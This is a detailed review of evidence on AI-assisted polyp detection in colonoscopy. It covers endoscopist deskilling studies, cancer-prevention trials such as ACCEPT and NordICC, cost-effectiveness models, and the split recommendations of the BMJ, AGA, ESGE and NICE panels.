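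In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues raise most of these problems, along with regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression to the mean could explain why rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, but rates at the two lower centres should then have risen, and they fell slightly.

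Colonoscopies with AI in the second period had an ADR of 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived. This could be because the doctors had become less attentive and the software made up for only part of the loss, or because the new patients had fewer adenomas.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title, accept the finding but dispute its meaning. They argue that when a tool takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. In their view, this is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with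 it off.

In a reply published with the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials. They repeat a suggestion from the original paper that doctors in the randomised trials may have done worse than usual without the software, which would exaggerate its benefit. That is possible where the same doctors worked with and without the software, but it cannot explain the gain in the Veterans study, where the control hospitals had not received the devices.

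### Norway and Japan

The Norwegian study looked for the same loss of skill and did not find it. The odds ratio for detection after CADe was removed, compared with the period before it was introduced, was 1.03 (interval 0.79 to 1.34) for the less experienced endoscopists and 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced ones. Both intervals lie above the Polish estimate of 0.69, but Pedersen and colleagues did not adjust these ratios for differences between patients. After the removal, the less experienced group's patients were older and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease, which was associated with fewer polyps in this study. Both changes would raise detection and could hide some loss of skill. The less experienced endoscopists also lost the gain they had made with CADe, so the software had apparently not taught them to find more polyps without it.

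The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would reassure a hospital that gives it up, but not one that uses it daily and has to manage without it when it breaks down. Some of the less experienced Norwegians also did very few colonoscopies in the last period, one of them only 14. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.

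Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied doctors who used CADe for three years at a Japanese hospital that had installed it in half of its endoscopy rooms. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with the software and 2,356 similar ones without it. Detection in the rooms without CADe did not decline. In those rooms, doctors who had an ADR of at least 25% before the installation continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. Ordinary learning over three years could have hidden some loss of skill, but a large and lasting loss should have been visible.

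Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the Japanese data, doctors found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers in the rooms without the software. They suggest that the software's boxes may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers report 31 cancers without CADe and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas (those with the most worrying tissue features) without CADe and 72 with it.

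The published percentages exaggerate the difference. They put high-grade adenomas at 4.6% without CADe and 3.0% with it, but these figures fit the counts only as shares of all the growths found, not of patients. CADe adds many small growths to that total, so the share of serious ones falls even if doctors find just as many. Per patient, high-grade adenomas were almost equally common (3.4% without CADe and 3.1% with it). Cancers were still found in more patients without CADe (1.3%) than with it (0.7%), a difference a little larger than chance would usually produce.

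The researchers reply that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for the software to make much difference, and that the patients probably differed in ways the records did not show. Such differences are the more likely explanation, but if the software did distract doctors from 2 cm cancers, that would be a far more serious harm than a lower adenoma detection rate. A randomised trial large enough to compare the number of cancers found with and without the software could test for this.

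## From more polyps found to fewer cancers: models and guidelines

No randomised trial of CADe has yet reported whether patients later have fewer bowel cancers or live longer. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a 2025 position statement by the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), reports that none of the 44 trials pooled by Soleymanjahi and colleagues studied either outcome. The belief that CADe prevents cancer therefore rests on studies that link a doctor's ADR to later cancers, and on computer models that project this link into the future. Guideline panels have given different advice after reviewing the same evidence.

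### ACCEPT, the trial that will count cancers

One trial with cancer and death as endpoints, ACCEPT, is under way. It began in Radom, Poland, in November 2021 and is meant to include about 220,000 people who have a colonoscopy in a screening programme, according to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*. Poland, Spain, Italy, Denmark, Sweden and Japan have joined. Participants have a colonoscopy with or without CADe. OmicsDI's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*, a copy of the registry entry, says the researchers will first compare detection of adenomas and advanced adenomas, then the number of colorectal cancers and deaths from them after ten years.

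By April 2024 ACCEPT had 10,000 participants. At that pace it would need about 50 years to reach its target, so it depends on many more hospitals joining, though the university reported that enrolment was speeding up. The first participants will not reach ten years of follow-up before late 2031.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that were taking part in ACCEPT. If doctors there have become worse at colonoscopy when the software is off, the trial could make the software look more useful than it is.

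### Why a doctor's ADR predicts cancer

Two large observational studies support using ADR as a surrogate for cancer. In 2014 Corley and colleagues published a study of 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 American gastroenterologists. Patients of doctors in the top fifth for ADR had about half the risk of an interval cancer compared with patients of doctors in the bottom fifth (hazard ratio 0.52). The 3% lower risk for each extra percentage point of ADR comes from this study.

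In 2017 Kaminski and colleagues reported on 294 endoscopists in the Polish screening programme, many of whom had raised their ADR. Patients of the doctors who improved had a lower risk of interval cancer than patients of those who did not (hazard ratio 0.63), and half the risk of dying from one. This is better evidence than a comparison of doctors with high and low ADRs, because it suggests that a doctor who improves can prevent more cancers. The doctors who improved may still have differed from the others in ways that nobody recorded.

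*Can Real-time Computer-Aided Detection Systems Diminish the Risk of Postcolonoscopy Colorectal Cancer?* (Madalinski and Prudham, 2021) presents the hopeful view that software could reduce interval cancers by helping doctors remove every polyp, including those that would have turned malignant. But the adenoma detection rate (ADR) is a useful surrogate for cancer prevention only if whatever raises it also prevents cancers. Computer-aided detection (CADe) adds mostly tiny adenomas, and it doesn't improve the technique that helps doctors with a high ADR find dangerous ones.

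The pooled trials give a rough idea of how much this matters. Without CADe, doctors found an adenoma in 367 of every 1,000 patients and an advanced lesion in 115, or about 31 for every 100 patients with an adenoma. With CADe, they found an adenoma in 80 more patients per 1,000. At the same ratio, they should also have found an advanced lesion in about 25 more, but the increase was only about 12. Judged by advanced lesions, a point of ADR gained from software is therefore worth about half as much as a point gained without it.

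Researchers also disagree about whether protection keeps growing as ADR rises. Areia, Mori and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence for screening colonoscopy*, describe a debate over a possible threshold, for example at an ADR of 20%, above which further gains would prevent few cancers. They also cite a study in which protection kept improving up to an ADR of 50%. *Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colonoscopy and Colorectal Cancer Prevention* (2026), an editorial on the Taiwanese trial by Hsu and colleagues, expresses doubt that each added point of ADR brings a proportional reduction in cancer, especially in patient groups where doctors already find many adenomas.

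### What colonoscopy itself prevents

CADe can only improve on the benefit of colonoscopy itself, which one large randomised trial, NordICC, has measured. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *Trial Finds Single Colonoscopy Lowers CRC Incidence but Not Mortality*, the trial followed 84,583 people aged 55 to 64 in Norway, Poland and Sweden. The researchers invited a randomly chosen third of them to a single screening colonoscopy and offered the others no screening.

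*Effect of Colonoscopy Screening on Risks of Colorectal Cancer and Related Death* (Bretthauer, Løberg and colleagues) reports that, over ten years, one case of colorectal cancer was prevented for every 455 people invited to screening. Deaths from all causes were almost identical in the two groups, at 11.03% and 11.04%. Oslo University Hospital's *European trial led by Michael Bretthauer fast-tracked in the The Lancet* summarises the 13-year results, published in May 2026. Colorectal cancer occurred in 1.46% of the invited group and 1.80% of the others (risk ratio 0.81, interval 0.71 to 0.90), or 34 fewer cases per 10,000 people invited. Among those who had the colonoscopy, the estimated reduction was 45% (risk ratio 0.55, interval 0.33 to 0.81). Together, the two risk ratios imply that about four in ten of those invited attended.

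Deaths from colorectal cancer were 0.41% in the invited group and 0.47% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance (risk ratio 0.88, interval 0.68 to 1.08). The researchers who planned the trial had expected 0.82% of unscreened people to die of the disease. Before the 13-year results came out, Brenner, Sergeev and colleagues (2025) argued in *Effects of Screening Colonoscopy on Colorectal Cancer Mortality* that ten years of follow-up was too short. They pointed to a Norwegian trial of sigmoidoscopy, which examines only the lower part of the bowel. In that trial, a difference in deaths appeared only after 9.5 years and was about four times as large at 12 years as at ten.

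Three more years of follow-up in NordICC have not shown the same pattern, and Oslo University Hospital concludes that the hope of a benefit on deaths "is not substantiated". That conclusion is a little strong, because the confidence interval still allows for a reduction of nearly a third. But NordICC followed 84,583 people for 13 years without settling whether colonoscopy prevents deaths from bowel cancer, so a trial of a small improvement to colonoscopy is very unlikely to show fewer deaths.

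NordICC's results can also be used to estimate how many cancers CADe might prevent. A 45% reduction from 1.80% means about 81 fewer cancers per 10,000 people examined. CADe raises the number of patients found to have an adenoma by about 22%. If the additional adenomas were as dangerous as the ones doctors already find, CADe would prevent about 18 more cancers per 10,000 over 13 years. If they were half as dangerous, it would prevent about nine. Given the uncertainty in NordICC's estimate, the 18 could be anywhere from seven to 26.

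### How a model turns an adenoma into a prevented cancer

Until results from ACCEPT are available, researchers use microsimulation, in which a computer follows a large number of invented people year by year. Areia and colleagues simulated 100,000 Americans from age 50 to 100. Each year, a simulated person can move to the next stage in a sequence that runs from no adenoma to a low-risk adenoma, a high-risk adenoma, early cancer, late cancer and death. Some cancers arise without an adenoma. The researchers set the yearly probabilities so that the model reproduced American cancer rates from 1994, before screening colonoscopy was widespread.

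They then added a colonoscopy every ten years from 50 to 80, which 60% of people attended. If the simulated doctor finds an adenoma, the person goes back to having none. If the doctor misses it, it may progress before the next examination. The model represents CADe as an increase in ADR from 28% to 40%. Areia and colleagues based this increase on an early meta-analysis in which the software raised ADR by 44%. They set the price of the software at $19 per colonoscopy.

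| Per 10,000 people, age 50 to 100 | No screening | Colonoscopy | Colonoscopy with CADe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancers | 597 | 333 | 305 |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 239 | 123 | 114 |
| Surveillance colonoscopies | – | 1,340 | 1,241 |
| Cost per person | $2,921 | $3,400 | $3,343 |

In the model, colonoscopy with CADe prevents 28 more cancers and eight or nine more deaths per 10,000 people than colonoscopy without it, and saves $57 per person. The 40% who never attend don't benefit from the software, and they account for most of the remaining cancers with or without CADe. When everyone attends, CADe cuts cancers by 29%, from 157 to 111 per 10,000.

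That 29% follows almost directly from an assumption in the model. If each percentage point of ADR lowers the risk by 3%, a 12-point gain lowers it by about 31%. Areia and colleagues acknowledge that their main result depends on assuming that the higher ADR reduces cancers. The model estimates costs and timing, but it cannot show whether adenomas found by the software behave like those behind the 3% figure.

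The 12-point gain is also larger than current evidence supports. The pooled trials show a gain of about eight points, and the Veterans study showed about five. When Areia and colleagues assumed that CADe did not improve the detection of high-risk adenomas, the saving fell from $57 to $22 per person. Some saving remained because small adenomas in the model can still grow into cancers over decades.

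CADe adds $77 per person to the cost of screening and reduces the cost of treating cancer by $134. If screening cost the same but CADe prevented less than about 57% of the cancers the model assumes it prevents, it would cost money overall.

In the same figures, full attendance without CADe prevents 440 cancers per 10,000 people compared with no screening. This suggests that raising attendance from 60% to a little over 66% would prevent about 28 more, as many as adding CADe would at 60% attendance.

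### The European model

The model behind the recent guidelines is more cautious. In *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025) simulated Europeans aged 60 to 69 for ten years, screened either with a single colonoscopy or with a FIT every other year and a colonoscopy if it was positive. The ESGE statement gives the inputs, which include results from a multinational trial of colonoscopy screening, evidently NordICC, and a 2024 cohort study of doctors' ADR and their patients' later cancers. Everybody in the model attends screening and follow-up.

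| Per 10,000 people, over ten years | Without CADe | With CADe | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers, colonoscopy screening | 82 | 71 | −11 (−43 to +21) |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer, colonoscopy screening | 15 | 13 | −2 |
| People who need surveillance, colonoscopy screening | 2,645 | 3,282 | +637 (+580 to +690) |
| Cancers, FIT screening | 582 | 577 | −5 (−33 to +15) |
| People who need surveillance, FIT screening | 5,226 | 5,308 | +82 (+38 to +126) |

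The ESGE statement also counts post-colonoscopy cancers separately, with 34 without CADe and 23 with it. These account for the whole difference. The number of other cancers is 48 either way, presumably because doctors find them at the screening. The model thus assumes that CADe prevents about a third of post-colonoscopy cancers, which is more than the 22% that an eight-point gain would give at 3% per point.

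Whether a third is believable depends on which of the extra adenomas would have become cancer. In the trials, CADe found about 2,200 more adenomas per 10,000 colonoscopies, about 100 of them advanced. If removing the 100 advanced ones prevented all 11 cancers, one in nine of them would have become cancer within ten years. If removing the other 2,100 did so, about one in 190 would have. The first is easier to believe, since large adenomas are the most likely to become cancer, but the interval for the gain in advanced lesions per colonoscopy includes zero. The predicted benefit therefore depends heavily on a gain that the trials have not firmly shown.

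Hassan and colleagues report that their results were sensitive to the assumed effects of screening on cancer risk and of CADe on ADR. The interval for cancers runs from 43 fewer to 21 more per 10,000, and they rated the certainty of every outcome as low.

ACCEPT is about the right size to test the prediction for cancers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82 to 71 per 10,000, a trial needs about 98,000 people per group, and ACCEPT's target is about 110,000. A trial would need about 550,000 per group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 15 to 13 per 10,000. CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*, a report to the European Union on the trial's early phase, mentions an absolute reduction in colorectal cancer of around 5%. This cannot be right because fewer than 1% of people in the model develop the disease. The figure probably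 comes from the Areia model, where screening prevented 44.2% of cancers without CADe and 48.9% with it.

Up to 6,000 fewer deaths a year are expected in Europe, according to the European Union's CORDIS page on the wider project. At two deaths averted per 10,000 colonoscopies, averting 6,000 would take 30 million colonoscopies a year. Following patients for more than ten years would add some averted deaths, but hardly enough to explain the difference between the two estimates.

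### Other models and their costs

Thiruvengadam and colleagues (2023) modelled what CADe must achieve to be worth its cost. They assumed it raised ADR from 26% to 37% and cost $75 per procedure. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* lists their results next to those of six other colonoscopy models, including a Japanese one by Sekiguchi and colleagues for people screened with FIT.

| Model | Period | Cancers prevented per 10,000 | Deaths prevented per 10,000 |
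|---|---|---|---|
| Thiruvengadam and colleagues, United States | Lifetime | 79 | 34 |
| Areia and colleagues, United States, everyone attends | Age 50 to 100 | 46 | 14 |
| Areia and colleagues, United States, 60% attend | Age 50 to 100 | 28 | 8 or 9 |
| Hassan and colleagues, Europe, colonoscopy screening | Ten years | 11 | 2 |
| Hassan and colleagues, Europe, FIT screening | Ten years | 5 | – |
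| Sekiguchi and colleagues, Japan, FIT screening | Age 40 to 74 | 4 | 1 |

The highest estimate of cancers prevented is about 20 times the lowest. The American models follow people for decades, include repeat colonoscopies and assume that the adenoma detection rate rises by 11 or 12 percentage points. In screening with the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), only people who test positive have a colonoscopy, so the software has fewer chances to help.

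Thiruvengadam and colleagues calculated that CADe would save $143 per person, and that it would remain cost-effective at up to an extra $579 per colonoscopy, or if it raised ADR from 26% to at least 30%. In their model, CADe still prevented 67 of the 79 cancers when it helped only doctors with an ADR below 25%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from helping the doctors with the lowest ADRs, for whom the observational link between ADR and cancer is least disputed. In the Japanese model, CADe saved no money and was cost-effective only at about 6,000 yen or less per use.

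Bustamante-Balén and colleagues also estimated a saving of about €208 per patient in a Spanish model, but their model combined CADe with software that judges whether a polyp is an adenoma. Doctors in the model left some harmless polyps in place and threw away others without sending them to a pathologist. Much of the saving would depend on doctors trusting the software enough to do this.

*Beyond diagnostic accuracy* warns that such models usually assume constant software performance and smooth adoption, and leave out the costs of training, maintenance and cybersecurity. It also describes the researchers behind the European model as free of commercial ties. Yet in the 2022 paper by Areia and colleagues, two of those researchers, Hassan and Repici, had declared paid work for Medtronic, which sells GI Genius.

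### The burden of extra follow-up

The two main models differ on follow-up. In the European model, CADe puts 637 more people per 10,000 under surveillance, about 58 for each cancer prevented. In the model by Areia and colleagues, the number of surveillance colonoscopies rises from 412 to 471 per 10,000 people in the first decade after screening, but later drops enough that the total falls, because doctors have already removed adenomas that would have become high-risk.

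Much of the difference comes from the follow-up rule Areia and colleagues assumed, in which a person with one or two small adenomas returns after ten years, just like a person with none. Under that rule, finding an extra tiny adenoma often leads to no extra colonoscopy. The less strictly a country's doctors follow such a rule, the closer its results will be to the European model. In the Taiwanese trial, more patients qualified for an early return under American guidelines but not under European ones.

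Follow-up means more laxatives, more days off work and perhaps years of worry about a growth that would never have harmed the patient. Bleeding and perforation (a hole in the bowel wall) did not increase significantly in the European model. But each surveillance colonoscopy takes an appointment that a hospital could give to somebody who has never had a colonoscopy. According to Areia and colleagues' figures, an unscreened person gains nearly ten times as much from colonoscopy as a screened person gains from adding CADe.

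### Three panels, one body of evidence

In 2025, three expert panels wrote guidance using the pooled trials and either the European model or a closely related analysis. All three used GRADE, a method in which a panel rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low and makes a strong or weak recommendation. A weak recommendation means informed patients could reasonably choose either way.

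| | BMJ panel | American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) | ESGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on CADe | Weak, against routine use | No recommendation | Weak, in favour |
| Patients covered | All adults having a colonoscopy | Adults having a colonoscopy | Screening and polyp surveillance only |
| Certainty about cancers | Benefit "highly uncertain" | Very low | Very low |
| What weighed most | Burden of surveillance | Lack of evidence on long-term outcomes | Chance of avoiding cancer |

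*Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) explains the BMJ panel's reasoning. The panel had three patient partners, 11 healthcare providers and seven methodologists, none with relevant competing interests. It judged that CADe had little or no effect on deaths, that its effect on cancers was very uncertain, and that many patients would bear the burden of extra follow-up. A review of patients' views found that patients valued lower mortality and good care but worried about anxiety, overdiagnosis and more frequent surveillance. The panel considered the question from an individual patient's perspective and left costs and the needs of health systems to a later update.

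*AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan and colleagues, 2025) drew on the same review as the BMJ panel. MDedge reports that the AGA panel found only very low certainty of evidence for several critical long-term outcomes. Shahnaz Sultan, who led the panel, told reporters that "AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions" and called the present software "version 1.0" (Patient Care Online, 2025). But the extra polyps in the blinded Chinese trial were mostly small, flat and the colour of the bowel lining, and so not easy for doctors to see. Her criticism makes more sense if she means that the software finds few of the polyps that matter most.

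In December 2024 the ESGE panel voted on two prepared statements, with thirteen members choosing the one in favour of CADe and six the one against. Members with financial interests in CADe products could join the discussion but not vote. The statement in favour gives more weight to the chance of avoiding cancer and death, and the one against to avoiding surveillance, anxiety and overdiagnosis. Both describe the benefit as uncertain, so the vote was mainly about values. The panel found no studies of patients' views on CADe specifically, so, like the BMJ panel, it had to guess what most patients would want.

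One paragraph of the ESGE text swaps the numbers of deaths with and without CADe, which are correct in its table. The discussion gives nine fewer cancers instead of 11. The certainty about cancers is "low" in the text but "very low" in the table.

The size of the predicted effects helps to explain the split. For every 10,000 people who choose CADe, the model predicts that 11 will avoid a cancer, two will avoid dying of one, and about 640 will have extra follow-up. Someone who dreads cancer may accept a one-in-16 chance of extra follow-up for a one-in-900 chance of avoiding cancer, while someone who dreads colonoscopies may not.

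The three panels are also not fully independent. Sultan was on the BMJ panel and helped build the European model, and Michael Bretthauer, who led NordICC, worked on both the model and the ESGE statement. The panels' disagreement therefore cannot come from access to different data, and their agreement that the benefit is small should not be counted as three separate confirmations.

### England: use now, evidence later

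In March 2026 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, chose a fourth course. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) tells patients that their doctors may use the software while the health service collects more evidence. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* names six products that hospitals can use during this period: CADDIE, CAD EYE, ENDO-AID, EndoScreener, GI Genius and MAGENTIQ-COLO. The plan excludes people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome. Hospitals may use four other products only in research.

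In Healthcare Management's *NICE conditionally recommends AI tools that spot warning signs of bowel cancer*, Neil Hawkins, vice-chair of the NICE committee, said the committee had seen clear evidence that the tools help doctors find more polyps, but needed more information on how this "translates into preventing cancer". The companies have four years to supply evidence. A draft plan for collecting it asked for an observational study that would record the adenoma detection rate by type and size of adenoma, the number of people sent for surveillance, and the number who develop cancer after a colonoscopy.

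The first two are realistic aims, and figures on adenoma size from ordinary hospitals would fill a gap that the Veterans study left. An effect on cancer is much harder to measure in four years. If the European model is right and the post-colonoscopy cancers it predicts are spread evenly over the decade, about ten per 10,000 patients would appear within three years without CADe, and about seven with it. A study would need more than 120,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Without randomisation, it would also have to rule out the possibility that the difference arose because hospitals with the software had better endoscopists.
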